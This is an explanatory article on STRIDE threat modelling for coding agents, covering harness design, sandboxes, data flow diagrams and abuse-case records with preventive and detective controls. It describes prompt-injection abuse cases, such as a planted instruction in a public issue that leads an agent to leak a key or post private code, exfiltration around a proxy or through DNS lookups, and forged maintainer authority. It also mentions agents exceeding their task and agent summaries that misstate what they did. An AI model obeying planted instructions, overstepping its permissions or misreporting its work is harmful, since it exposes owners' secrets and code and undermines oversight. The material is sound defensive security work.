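# STRIDE Threat Modelling for Coding Agents: Abuse Cases and Their Preventive and Detective Controls

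## Coding agents, STRIDE and the two kinds of control

STRIDE is a method for finding security threats in the design of a computer system. The name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg introduced it at Microsoft in 1999 for teams that built operating systems, servers and office software. Users typically draw a diagram of their system, ask which of the six threats could occur at each part, and choose measures against the ones they find.

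A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, edit code and run commands towards a goal. For example, a developer might ask it to fix failing date tests, and it would search the code, change a function and run the tests, trying again until they pass. The agent needs access to private source code to do this. It can often reach passwords and keys too, and it reads a lot of text written by strangers. Threat modelling a coding agent means working out how someone could use that access against the agent's owner, which measures would prevent this, and which would detect it.

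### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, runs in a loop that turns some of that text into actions.

1. The harness assembles the input. It joins the vendor's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, the project's instruction file (a file such as AGENTS.md, with guidance for the agent), the developer's request and the record of the session so far. The model carries no memory of its own from one call to the next, so whatever it needs to know has to be in this input.
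2. The model proposes a tool call. It writes a short structured piece of text that names a tool and its arguments, for instance the command that runs the project's tests. Nothing has yet happened on any machine.
3. The harness applies its permission rules. A rule can let the call through, refuse it, or hold it until the developer approves.
4. The command runs in the sandbox, an enforced limit on the files, network addresses, processes and devices that the agent's commands can reach. Outside the sandbox lies the host, the machine with the developer's own tools and credentials.
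5. The result returns to the model. The harness adds the output, say a list of failed tests, to the session record and assembles the next input.

The loop ends when the model answers without proposing another call, or when the developer or a preset limit stops it. A small repair can take dozens of rounds.

The permission rules and the sandbox both restrict the agent, but the sandbox also restricts the programs that the agent's commands launch. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which draws on the experience of the company's AI Red Team, points out that a harness can inspect a call before it starts, but once the command has launched another program, the harness can neither observe nor control what that program does. Attackers exploit this gap by using a permitted tool to reach a forbidden one. A rule that permits "run the tests",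 for example, permits whatever the test files contain, and the agent may have written those files a minute earlier. A sandbox that the operating system enforces covers every process inside it, however the process started.

Asking the developer to approve each action does not close the gap either. According to NVIDIA, manual approval is the most common way to manage the risk, but people who have to approve actions all day start approving them without reading. The Red Team therefore wants prompts to be rare. The agent should read and write freely in its workspace, except for configuration files. The system should automatically allow a few named operations outside the workspace and refuse everything else unless the developer approves that one case.

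Some code never passes through the loop, so a diagram that shows only the five steps will miss it. Many harnesses run hooks, which are commands tied to an event such as the developer submitting a request. They also start MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to the agent through the Model Context Protocol. Hooks and the servers' start-up commands often run outside the sandbox.

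### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction. Suppose a stranger opens an issue in a public project, describes a believable bug, and adds a sentence telling any automated assistant to quote the project's settings file in its reply. When a developer asks the agent to look into the issue, the agent fetches it and the harness adds the text to the session record. The model then receives the stranger's sentence in the same input as the developer's request, even though the stranger never had an account on the developer's machine. NVIDIA calls this indirect form the primary threat to coding agents and lists malicious repositories and pull requests, a project's change history, instruction files, and MCP server responses as routes for it.

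A language model cannot reliably ignore a stranger's instructions in a tool result because, in ordinary use, it has no separate channel for untrusted text. Web programs once had a similar problem with databases. They pasted a visitor's input straight into a database query, so a visitor who typed a fragment of query language could get the database to run it. The dependable fix was to send the query and the input separately, so that the database never reads the input as a command. With a language model, the harness marks which text came from the developer and which from a tool, and training teaches the model to give the developer's words more weight. But the marks are part of the same input. They make some outputs more likely and others less, and nothing in the mechanism prevents a sentence in a tool result from determining the next tool call.

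The text a coding agent reads should often determine what it does next. An error message is useful because the agent acts on it. A project's README may specify a library version for the tests, or an issue may call for times in UTC, and the developer wants the agent to follow both. An agent that disregarded every instruction it found in a file would be close to useless, so the model has to judge which instructions serve the developer's request, and it can judge wrongly. Better training and filters make such errors less frequent, but they do not make the model's judgement a boundary like file permissions, and an attacker whose first wording fails can usually write another with little effort.

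It is sensible to assume that the agent will sometimes follow hostile text, and to focus on limiting what happens next. The three controls that NVIDIA treats as mandatory block connections to arbitrary network addresses, file writes outside the workspace, and any change to configuration files, all without needing to recognise malicious text.

Prompt injection is also a means of causing harm rather than a harm in itself. The same planted sentence might lead to a leaked key, a weakened function or a deleted branch, which is one reason people disagree about where prompt injection belongs in STRIDE.

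### The six categories

*The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) is a memo to Microsoft's product teams, dated 1 April. It appeared in an internal company journal, and outsiders could not read it for more than a decade. Adam Shostack calls it revolutionary in *20 Years of STRIDE*. He contrasts it with a paper on smart cards that he and Bruce Schneier wrote at about the same time, which presented the results of the experts' own thinking. Kohnfelder and Garg gave other people a structure for finding threats themselves.

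They first distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. A threat is any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that can have an undesirable effect on the system's resources. A vulnerability is a characteristic of the system that makes the threat possible. An attack is an action by a malicious intruder who exploits vulnerabilities to carry out the threat. With a coding agent, the threat might be that an outsider obtains the key to a paid service. The vulnerability is that commands in the sandbox can both read the key and contact any address, and the attack is planting a sentence in an issue.

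The phrase "malicious or otherwise" matters more for coding agents than it did for most software in 1999. If an agent misreads a request and deletes a week of unsaved work, the loss is a threat in Kohnfelder and Garg's sense even though there was no attack. A threat model limited to intruders would omit it.

By definition, threats come from the design, so a team can list them before anyone has written the code. Once the code exists, the team searches it for vulnerabilities and then repairs them.

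| Category | Property it violates | Meaning | Example with a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | Posing as another person, program or site | A rogue program poses as the company's MCP server for issues, and the harness connects to it |
| Tampering | Integrity | Changing data or code without authority | Planted text leads the agent to rewrite the instruction file that later sessions load |
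| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denying an action, with no record to settle the matter | A harmful change carries the developer's name, and no log shows whether the developer or the agent made it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to someone with no right to it | A command in the sandbox sends a service key to an outside address |
| Denial of service | Availability | Making a system unusable or slower for its users | A task that never finishes uses up the team's monthly budget for model calls |
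| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Gaining abilities that nobody granted | A sandboxed command writes a file that a program on the host later runs with the developer's rights |

The pairing of threats with properties comes from a chart Shostack published while helping Microsoft's teams with threat modelling; he calls the first property "authentication". The teams had previously brainstormed threats, and he found that brainstorming worked much better with some structure. The chart accompanied STRIDE-per-element, a procedure for checking each part of a diagram against only the categories that usually apply to parts of its type.

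Shostack's chart and Kohnfelder and Garg's memo define repudiation slightly differently. Shostack defines it as a person claiming not to have done something, with examples such as "I didn't send that email". Kohnfelder and Garg, who call it "repudiability", emphasize the lack of a trace showing who performed an illegal operation. Their version suits coding agents better, because an agent has no reputation to protect and rarely needs to deny anything, but a team that finds a strange change in its code still has to establish whether a colleague, an agent or an intruder made it.

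The categories overlap. Kohnfelder and Garg observe that spoofing can hide who performed an action, that tampering with a security log produces repudiation, and that elevation of privilege can open the way to tampering. Many attacks run through several categories in turn, as one small break-in leads to the next. There is little point in arguing over the single correct label for an incident, because the labels are there to make sure someone considers all six categories.

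The memo exempts desktop applications from elevation of privilege, and possibly from repudiation, because the operating system underneath separates the users and keeps the records. That exemption does not fit a coding agent on a laptop, even though the agent looks like a desktop application. The harness has its own permission rules, which are invisible to the operating system, and if the agent runs under the developer's account, the system's records will attribute its actions to the developer. Kohnfelder and Garg do name Office macros, small programs that travel inside documents, as a way an application can expose the system beneath it. That example, now more than twenty years old, resembles prompt injection, in which a document carries instructions to a program with the user's rights.

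### Abuse cases

The heading "Information disclosure" is too general for a team to choose a control, because it doesn't specify which file might leak, how, or to whom. Software engineers already had a format for that kind of detail, the use case, which is a short account of how someone uses a system to get something done, such as withdrawing cash from a machine. Around 2000, two pairs of researchers adapted the format to describe how someone might misuse a system.

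In *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis*, McDermott and Fox (1999) wanted something that developers without training in mathematical security models could use. They define an abuse case as a type of complete interaction between a system and one or more actors that results in harm to the system, an actor or a stakeholder. Because the interaction must be complete, they do not count an outsider learning a secret session key as an abuse case if nobody has yet used the key to read a message or change a record. They do count it once the outsider posts the key on a public website.

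By that standard, no harm has been done yet when an agent reads a poisoned issue. The abuse case continues until the service key reaches the stranger or the altered code reaches a customer. Describing the whole sequence helps a defender because a control can be placed at each step.

McDermott and Fox add that an abuse case description should include the least privilege needed to cause the harm, since attackers seldom need total control of a machine, and the range of privileges above that minimum. It should also describe the actor's resources, skills and objectives. In their example, a teaching laboratory on the internet, the "Script Kiddie" works alone with other people's tools and gives up after about 24 hours, while the "Nazgul" has an organisation's budget and up to 90 days. Which defences are good enough depends on this profile. They suggest that a 40-bit encryption key might be enough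 against a Script Kiddie but not against a Nazgul. They acknowledge that abuse cases are deliberately ambiguous and incomplete, and unsuitable for high assurance.

The parallel term "misuse case" comes from Sindre and Opdahl's *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, which defines it as "a function that the system should not allow", a completed sequence of actions that ends in loss for the organization or a stakeholder. McDermott and Fox keep abuse cases in a separate diagram, but Sindre and Opdahl draw wanted and unwanted functions together because so many threats work through a system's normal functions. This is especially true of coding agents. The agent that leaks a settings file does it by reading the file and posting a comment, and the developer wanted it to be able to do both. Drawing the functions together lets a team consider a feature along with the defences it needs.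 If letting the agent post comments opens a dangerous misuse case that only an expensive defence can close, the team may decide to leave that feature out.

Sindre and Opdahl also linked abuse cases to their controls. Their diagrams use two arrows, "prevents" and "detects", which run from a protective function to the misuse it counters. In their online shop example, encrypting messages prevents a misuse and monitoring the system detects one. Their written template has separate entries for a prevention guarantee, the outcome the system assures whenever prevention works, and a detection guarantee, the outcome it assures whenever detection works. They advise against choosing defences too early, because requirements should state what the customer wants to avoid and leave how to stop it to design.

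An abuse case for a coding agent, then, is a short account of who misuses which part of the system, by what route and with what harm. The stranger's issue makes a serviceable one:

An outsider with a free account on the code-hosting site plants an instruction in an issue. While working on that issue, the agent reads a service key from the settings file in its workspace and posts the key in a public comment. The outsider uses the key to run up charges on the company's account until someone revokes it. The attack takes an afternoon and no special skill, and the agent needs only its ordinary permissions to read the workspace and comment on issues.

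Here, an outsider intends the harm and the agent carries it out. The threat model has to name both so that it covers the outsider's aims and means and makes clear which of the agent's privileges were used to do the damage.

### Preventive and detective controls

A control is any measure that reduces a risk, whether a piece of software or a rule for staff. *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts controls by what they do. Preventative controls, such as separating networks, reduce or eliminate specific instances of a vulnerability. Detective controls warn of a successful or attempted threat event, as when an intrusion detection system alerts an operator that someone on the network has downloaded an unapproved program. NIST also lists deterrent controls, such as a warning banner; corrective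 controls, which limit the damage afterwards; and compensating controls, which make up for a weakness in another control.

An older NIST risk guide, published in 2002 and since withdrawn, listed only two types of control and defined them in terms of security policy. Preventive controls inhibit attempts to violate the policy, and detective controls warn of violations or attempted violations. For abuse cases, the older and newer definitions are nearly equivalent. A preventive control stops the abuse case before harm occurs, and a detective control reveals it while it happens or afterwards.

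Detection matters as much as prevention for coding agents, because the developer has to grant the agent many of the abilities an attacker would want, and blocking all of them would make the agent useless. Where prevention has to leave a gap, the damage depends heavily on how soon somebody notices. A leaked key does much less damage if the owner revokes it within ten minutes than if it works for a month. However, a detective control only helps if somebody sees its output. An intrusion detection system, as NIST describes it, alerts an operator, while a log file gives no warning unless somebody opens it.

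O'Reilly's *Comparing the Classes of Controls* notes that many controls combine types. An egress proxy, for example, is a gateway that limits which outside addresses sandboxed processes can contact and records their requests. It might permit only the code-hosting site and a software package registry, and be the sandbox's only way out.

Suppose a hostile instruction leads the agent to try to send the service key to an unknown server. The proxy refuses the connection because the address isn't on its list, so the key stays inside. This is a preventive control, which the 2002 guide classes as access control enforcement. The proxy also records the time, session and address in an audit trail, which the guide counts among detective controls. The record is useful even though the attack failed, but someone on the security team has to review it. Some text in that session may have steered the agent,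 in which case the text is probably still there and other agents may be reading it. Or a developer may have needed a harmless site that nobody had put on the list.

The proxy does not prevent a leak through a public comment, because the code-hosting site is on the list and the connection is allowed. How much the proxy helps detect the leak depends on what it records. Most web traffic is encrypted, and a proxy that does not decrypt it can record only the name of the site, the time and the amount of data. The entry for the leak then looks like the hundred legitimate ones around it. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can distinguish reading an issue from posting a comment, so the team could block posting or raise an alert when an agent posts. However, that proxy also has access to the content of everything the agent sends, including its secrets.

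Because the proxy both blocks and records connections, one fault can disable both controls. If a process in the sandbox reaches the network without going through the proxy, the proxy can neither refuse the connection nor record it. DNS lookups are one such route, because a program can hide data in the names it looks up, so NVIDIA recommends that sandboxes send lookups only to designated, trusted servers. A team that relies on the proxy for prevention benefits from a second source of detection that does not depend on the same path. For the stolen key, that could be the paid service's usage log, where a request from an unfamiliar address would appear however the key got out.

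## From a system diagram to a list of abuse cases

Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling*, warn that a team working from memory finds only the threats that somebody remembers that day. Shostack, in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008), describes a more systematic procedure for engineers with little security training. They draw the system, go through it part by part to find threats, decide what to do about each one, and check the result. Microsoft had earlier told its engineers to "think like an attacker", which Shostack compares to asking a security expert to think like a professional chef. The instruction meant nothing to many of the engineers.

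### The deployment

Suppose a company sells invoicing software. Its source code is private, but anyone can report a bug in a public issue tracker on the same code-hosting site. An outside contributor reports that an invoice issued on 31 January falls due on 3 March instead of the end of February, and a developer asks the coding agent to fix it.

The harness fetches the issue and calls the model provider. The commands the model proposes run in a sandboxed shell on a working copy of the code. If the tests need a package, the shell fetches it from a registry through the egress proxy. When the tests pass, the shell pushes a branch to the company's private repository, also through the proxy, and opens a pull request there. The proxy gets the token for these steps from a credential broker, a service outside the sandbox that uses secrets on the agent's behalf without revealing them to it. The shell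 never holds the token. The developer then opens the changed files in an editor and builds the program with ordinary tools on the host.

A data flow diagram of this system has four types of element:

- External entities are people and systems outside the team's control: the developer, the outside contributor, the code host, the package registry and the model provider.
- Processes are running code: the harness, the sandboxed shell, the egress proxy, the credential broker and the host tools.
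- Data stores hold data at rest: the workspace, the configuration and instruction files, the secret store and the audit log.
- Data flows carry data between the other elements. There are 13 of them.

In the diagram, external entities are rectangles, processes are circles, stores are pairs of parallel lines and flows are arrows. Hernan and colleagues accept any other representation that breaks the system into parts, and a table is easier to keep up to date than a drawing.

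| No. | Data flow | What it carries | Trust boundary it crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer to harness | Requests and approvals | None |
| 2 | Contributor to harness | The text of the issue | Network |
| 3 | Harness and model provider | Assembled input, proposed tool calls | Network |
| 4 | Harness to shell | Commands and their output | Sandbox |
| 5 | Shell and workspace | Source files, test results | None |
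| 6 | Shell to proxy | Requests to outside addresses | Sandbox |
| 7 | Proxy and registry | Packages | Network |
| 8 | Proxy to code host | The branch and the pull request | Network |
| 9 | Secret store to broker | The code-host token | None |
| 10 | Broker to proxy | The token, for one request | Secrets |
| 11 | Configuration to harness | Permission rules, project guidance | None |
| 12 | Workspace to host tools | The changed files | Sandbox |
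| 13 | Processes to log | Records of what each process did | Log |

A trust boundary is a place where data or commands pass between parts with different privileges or owners. The network boundary separates the company from everyone else. The sandbox boundary surrounds the shell and the workspace. The secrets boundary surrounds the broker and the secret store, which only the broker's account can read. The log boundary surrounds the security team's log server, where other processes can add records but not change them. The harness writes the records for the shell, so nothing in the sandbox needs to reach that server. Flow 1 crosses no boundary because the harness runs under the developer's account.

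Hernan and colleagues call trust boundaries perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram, and two of the decisions here could have been made differently. The workspace is a folder on the host's disk, but it belongs inside the sandbox boundary because any sandboxed command can change its files. Flow 12 therefore crosses a boundary even though the developer is only opening a file on their own laptop. The instruction file is in the same folder, but it counts as part of a separate store because its contents direct how the harness behaves and the sandbox gives the shell read-only access to it. The table therefore has no flow from the shell to the configuration, and it is accurate only as long as the read-only setting works. Shostack's validation step includes checking that the final diagram matches the final code.

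Hernan and colleagues also give some rules for spotting a bad diagram. Data cannot move by itself, so every flow needs a process at one end, and all 13 have one. Similar elements within one boundary can be merged, which is why flow 13 stands for several processes. Every store needs a writer and a reader, but this diagram shows nobody reading the audit log, writing the configuration or putting the token into the secret store. In Hernan and colleagues' own example, a sales database has no reader, and they reject the excuse that the reader is out of scope. The invoicing team can add the missing arrows, or write down who does each job and have a reviewer confirm it. The example here uses the second option to stay small.

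It also simplifies flow 2. The contributor types the issue into the code host's website, and the harness fetches it from there. Drawing the flow straight from the contributor shows who wrote the text.

The table also doesn't show a boundary inside the harness, where trusted and untrusted text are combined in the same input. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* treats this assembly of the prompt as a security boundary. It advises teams to regard every boundary where outside data can influence prompts, memory or actions as high-risk by default. A second, more detailed diagram of the harness would show this boundary. For a first pass, drawing the harness as one circle is enough, provided whoever examines it remembers that some of the input text is untrusted.

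### Ninety-two questions

The team could ask about all six STRIDE threats for each of the diagram's 27 elements, which makes 162 questions. STRIDE-per-element reduces this to 92 by keeping only the threats that usually apply to each type of element.

| Element type | Threats to consider | Elements | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | S, R | 5 | 10 |
| Process | S, T, R, I, D, E | 5 | 30 |
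| Data flow | T, I, D | 13 | 39 |
| Data store | T, I, D | 4 | 12 |
| Extra question for a log | R | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 92 |

The total is 2×5 + 6×5 + 3×13 + 3×4 + 1 = 92 pairs of threat and element. For each pair, the team asks how the threat could happen to that element and what would follow. For tampering with flow 12, for example, the team asks how somebody could alter the files that the developer's build tools are about to read.

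Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling* explains some of the omissions. A data store only holds data and runs with no privileges, so there are none to elevate. An external entity may be a person. Somebody can impersonate that person, and the person can deny having done something, but it makes little sense to ask how the team would protect them from tampering. Logs get the additional R because they are the usual defence against repudiation, so an attacker who wants to deny something may attack the log, for instance by flooding it with entries. The post applies R to every data store, which would bring the total here to 95, while Shostack applies it only to logs.

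The chart derives from Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard's unpublished analysis of publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and of cases handled by Microsoft's security response centre. Shostack does not claim that it applies everywhere, and he expects other organisations to extend or replace it. He notes that it omits disclosure by an external entity. The invoicing company's model provider is one such entity, since it receives private code with every call and might keep it. The team should add the question of disclosure by the provider by hand.

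Ninety-two questions are a lot for one bug fix, but the diagram is small. Shostack says a typical diagram has 10 to 150 elements. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies a real business system in which language-model agents process customers' emails and write market reports. Its diagram has 2 external entities, 10 processes, 7 data stores and 27 data flows. The same chart would produce 166 questions for that system, not counting any extra ones for logs.

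Training slides that Shostack presented in 2008 set the minimum at applying STRIDE to each element that touches a trust boundary. In the invoicing company's diagram, doing only this minimum removes the developer, the configuration, the secret store and flows 1, 5, 9 and 11. That leaves 72 questions, but the 20 it removes include tampering with the instruction file and disclosure of the secret store, which are among the most damaging things that could happen here. Hernan and colleagues discuss a similar flow that lies entirely within a boundary. They write that a strict theorist would ignore it, while a practitioner would reply that anything can fail. Hernan and colleagues would still look at it, but with less effort than they would spend on an exposed flow. This seems right for a coding agent too, since a single wrong file permission can move an element from inside a boundary to outside it.

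### Merging and discarding questions

Most of the questions will not become abuse cases. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, Analyzing the threats to PlaySound* works through a complete example for a small Windows function that plays a sound file. Its diagram produces 33 questions. The article dismisses the 15 about data flows together because the flows stay inside a single process, and it dismisses repudiation by the calling program because nobody will deny having played the sound. It accepts one disclosure threat as a risk because the function is meant to play a file's contents.

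Some of the dismissed questions still apply in another form, because the command that tells the function which sound to play may come from a web page, and a hostile command could damage the process that receives it. The author merges tampering, denial of service and elevation of privilege into one entry because the same check on the incoming text deals with all three. A good general rule is to merge two questions if the same controls address both, and otherwise to keep them separate.

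Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed the second half of that rule in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, which applies STRIDE to the source code of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its user's own computer. They split tampering into untrusted text entering the prompt and untrusted data reaching the code that runs tools. Cleaning up text before it enters the prompt does nothing about a dangerous file path that the model produces later, so an auditor needs to look for missing checks in both places.

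A few decisions for the invoicing company might look like this:

| Question | Decision | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure through flow 6, flow 8 or the proxy | Merge | A limit on what the agent's token can do, and the same alerts, cover all three |
| Spoofing of the registry; tampering with flow 7 | Merge | The check of the registry's certificate covers both |
| Tampering with the workspace by an installed package | Keep separate | The genuine registry can deliver a hostile package, and its certificate will be valid |
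| Spoofing of the shell | Discard | The harness starts the shell itself and uses a private channel to it. Reopen if the shell moves to a remote machine |
| Repudiation by the contributor | Discard | No decision depends on who is behind the account. Reopen if the company starts to pay for bug reports |
| Denial of service on flow 3 | Accept | If the model provider is unreachable, the developer fixes the bug by hand. Reopen if releases come to depend on the agent |

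A recorded reason should be something a colleague can check. For example, somebody can find out in six months whether "the harness uses a private channel" is still true. "Nobody would bother" can't be checked this way, and Hernan and colleagues tell teams to assume that someone will want their data even if they can't imagine why. Kohnfelder and Garg accept that it is often reasonable to leave denial-of-service threats unaddressed, but they want the team to identify each one and justify the decision.

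Low likelihood is also a poor reason to leave out an abuse case. In its guidance on AI systems, Microsoft recommends ranking threats by impact and using likelihood only to choose the response, because an event with odds of one in a million can occur thousands of times a day in a worldwide service. An invoicing company with a few hundred agent sessions a day is less likely to see such an event by chance, but an attacker can work to make it happen. Hernan and colleagues make the same point about ordinary software, where an attacker can set up the exact conditions that trigger a flaw, even if it has only a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing by accident.

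Readers can also use the reasons to judge whether a decision applies to them. Zhang and colleagues drop denial of service because resource exhaustion generally shows up only while a program runs, and they were reading source code. They drop repudiation because it concerns the integrity of the audit log, which they were not examining. These are sound reasons for a code audit, but they don't apply to the invoicing company, which runs its agent every day and has a log to protect.

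Three questions from Zhang and colleagues help turn each remaining question into a story: what attacker-controlled data crosses the boundary, what privileged operation follows, and which component sits between the two? For tampering with flow 12, the data are files that a sandboxed command wrote, and the operation is a build that runs with the developer's full rights. The component in between is the build tool, so the team should look there for a missing check.

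### The adversaries

An abuse case also needs somebody, or something, that causes the harm. The invoicing company works with a list of five:

- An outside contributor has a free account on the code-hosting site and can write issues and comments. The text reaches the harness by flow 2.
- A compromised dependency is a package that contains hostile code, perhaps because somebody took over its maintainer's account. It arrives by flow 7 and runs in the shell as soon as a test loads it, whatever the model does.
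- A hostile repository is an entire project prepared by an outsider, with its own instruction file, settings and build scripts. A developer might open one when a customer sends a sample project to reproduce a bug. The outsider's text then fills both the workspace and the instruction file.
- A careless insider works for the company and means no harm, but pastes a live key into a test file or approves forty commands without reading them.
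- An agent that errs or exceeds its task has no attacker behind it. It might delete a colleague's branch because the name looked out of date.

Careless insiders are a long-known threat. Kohnfelder and Garg describe administrators who browse the web with full administrative rights, and observe that such misuse is more often unintentional than malicious. They also concede that software can do very little against a rogue administrator. The list leaves out malicious developers for a similar reason, since they could take the company's code without an agent.

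The compromised dependency and the erring agent are the easiest adversaries to forget. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three threat modelling methods, all made for AI systems, to the email and report system and compared the results with a list of ten main risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit security organisation. None of the methods produced a threat under "supply chain vulnerabilities", which would cover a compromised dependency, or "excessive agency", which covers an agent that does more than it should. The study covered only one system, and the researchers matched threats to headings by their own judgement. Still, it takes a team little effort to put both adversaries on the list and go through the diagram once for each.

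### The abuse-case record

Seven members of the team behind that system told Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues that they would need templates, short training sessions, a link to their ticketing system and clear ownership before they adopted such methods. They had read a report about the methods but had not tried them, so their answers are evidence of what they wanted rather than of what works. Their requests are consistent with Shostack's experience at Microsoft, where treating threats as bugs and countermeasures as features helped because developers already knew how to handle both.

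A record for each abuse case can serve as such a ticket. It has eleven fields: identifier, STRIDE letter, adversary, element and boundary, steps, harm, preventive control, detective control, owner, test and residual risk. The identifier should not contain the STRIDE letter, or it will have to change whenever the team reclassifies the abuse case. The owner is one person, who is responsible for both controls even if other people operate them. The residual risk is the harm that remains possible with the controls in place. Microsoft's guidance on AI systems describes this risk as an expected property of systems whose output varies, not an engineering failure. An empty residual risk field therefore probably means that nobody has considered it.

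Because the STRIDE categories overlap, analysts need a rule for choosing a record's letter. They find the step where the control acts, identify which property the company would lose at that step without the control, and use the corresponding letter from Shostack's *STRIDE chart* (2007). A record can carry a second letter if it has another control at a step where the company would lose a different property.

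Under this rule, prompt injection needs no letter of its own. For example, a contributor might hide an instruction in a bug report so that the agent publishes private code. If the team limits where the agent can post, the control acts when the code is about to leave and protects confidentiality, so the letter is I. If the team instead filters the bug report before it enters the prompt, the control protects the integrity of the harness's input, so the letter is T. A team that does both writes "I, T".

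Zhang and colleagues classify flaws in much the same way, by where the check is missing. When untrusted text from a web request ends up in a log, they file the flaw under network and communication, which includes logging, because that is where a programmer would fix it. They don't file it under prompt handling just because the text came from outside. Classifying flaws this way lets the people who maintain a particular kind of control find the relevant cases under one STRIDE letter.

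A record should rarely have a second letter. Somebody who gains full control of a machine can do almost anything, so a record that listed every consequence would have all six letters. Shostack (2014), in *Threat Trees*, keeps to first-order threats for this reason. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a textbook chapter, still recommends noting real overlaps because they help a team assess its countermeasures later. When the choice of letter is unclear, Hernan and colleagues advise readers not to "get too hung up over the terminology".

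Here is the full record for the contributor's bug report:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AC-01 |
| STRIDE letter | I |
| Adversary | Outside contributor with a free account, no special skill and an afternoon to spare |
| Element and boundary | Flow 8, from the proxy to the code host, across the network boundary. Also covers disclosure through flow 6 and the proxy |
| Steps | 1. The contributor hides an instruction in a believable bug report. 2. The harness adds the report to the model's input. 3. The model treats the instruction as part of its task and proposes a command that posts source code as a comment. 4. The shell sends the request to the proxy, which forwards it. 5. The code host publishes the comment in the public tracker |
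| Harm | Anyone can read and copy private code. Deleting the comment does not bring back the copies |
| Preventive control | The proxy removes any credential that a sandboxed process supplies. The broker provides a token that can write only to the private repository, so the code host refuses the comment |
| Detective control | The proxy alerts the security engineer to every refused write. A separate monitor reads the code host's activity record and raises an alert if the agent's account posts anything in public |
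| Owner | The platform engineer |
| Test | From the sandboxed shell, a tester tries to comment in a test tracker, first without a credential and then with the tester's own. Both attempts must fail and trigger an alert within five minutes. The tester then posts a harmless comment from the agent's account, outside the sandbox, to check the monitor. Repeat after every change to the proxy, the token or the code host's settings |
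| Residual risk | A process that gets around the proxy could post under another account, and neither alert would notice. Code could also leave in requests to the package registry, which needs a record of its own |

The preventive control has two parts because limiting the company's token isn't enough. An outsider could include a token of their own in the bug report, and the agent could use it to post under the outsider's account. To remove such a token, the proxy has to decrypt traffic to the code host.

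The two alerts cover different failures. If the control works, the security engineer learns from the proxy's alert that something tried to publish code, and can look for the text that caused the attempt. If somebody has given the token too many rights, the code host accepts the comment, so there is no refusal for the proxy to report. The monitor would still detect the comment because it reads the code host's own record.

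The tester runs the commands directly, without the model. If the test used a planted bug report instead, it would also pass whenever the model ignored the instruction, and a broken token limit could go unnoticed for months. A team may well want to measure separately how often its model follows planted text.

Shostack lists four responses to a threat in order of preference: redesign, standard countermeasures, unusual countermeasures used with caution, and acceptance of the risk. The response to AC-01 is mostly redesign. The agent can no longer comment in public, so the developer has to reply to the contributor who found the date bug. If the company later wants the agent to answer bug reports itself, somebody will have to give its token more permissions, and the platform engineer should review AC-01 again before that happens.

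## Spoofing and repudiation: establishing who acted

Spoofing and repudiation belong together because, as Kohnfelder and Garg observed, a false identity also conceals who acted. Suppose an outsider pushes a commit under a developer's name. The developer truthfully denies making it, but a developer who had made it could say the same, and the record wouldn't show who was telling the truth. Many controls therefore work against both threats. An identity check when someone acts leaves evidence for later, and even a complete log is of little use if the names in it are false.

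Attackers can spoof websites and files as well as people. Shostack's chart, which Microsoft published, lists Bill Gates's account name, the company's web address and a Windows system file as examples. With a coding agent, a commenter might pose as a maintainer, a server as the invoicing company's own, or a package as a well-known library. Some identities don't need checking, though. Hernan and colleagues describe authentication as establishing who the users are, unless "you're willing to accept anonymous users", as the invoicing company is in its bug tracker. It needs to know who somebody is only where a permission, an approval or a later investigation depends on it.

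| Identifier | Letter | Abuse case | Preventive control | Detective control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-02 | S | An outsider claims a maintainer's authority in the text of an issue | The harness takes authority from account permissions | Alert when a session containing an outsider's text meets a refusal or changes unrelated files |
| AC-03 | S | A forged message, tool or package passes for a trusted source | Fixed lists of tool servers and packages | Alert when a session asks for something not on the lists |
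| AC-04 | S | An agent or a thief acts with the developer's credentials | A separate agent account with short-lived, narrow tokens | Alert when the agent's account is active outside a session |
| AC-05 | R | Nobody can tell whether an agent or a person made a commit | Signed commits, with separate keys for agents and people | Nightly comparison of signatures with session records |
| AC-06 | R | The log lacks an action, or the agent has altered the log | Records go outside the sandbox, to append-only storage | Sequence numbers and a hash chain |
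| AC-07 | R | The agent's summary differs from what it did | The harness fills in the facts from its records | Comparison of the summary with system records |

### Authority claimed in text

Suppose someone comments on the date bug, claims to be the lead maintainer writing from a private account, and says the fix should also remove a check in the payment code. The model cannot verify the claim, because it receives only text about the commenter, and it may propose the change.

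The code host records which account posted each comment and what that account can do in the repository. The harness should look up this information by account ID, since anyone can choose a display name, and accept tasks and approvals only from accounts with write access. It can still give the model comments from other accounts as information about the bug, but those comments can't start a session or extend the agent's permissions, because the harness enforces the write-access rule regardless of how the model interprets the text.

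SC Media reports a test of the opposite arrangement. The company Manifold forged the author name and email address on a commit, and an AI reviewer approved it without independently checking the code. The workflow had a rule to automatically approve requests from "recognized industry legends". The test is therefore weak evidence of how reviewers behave under more careful rules, but it shows the danger of basing approval on an author name, which anyone can forge.

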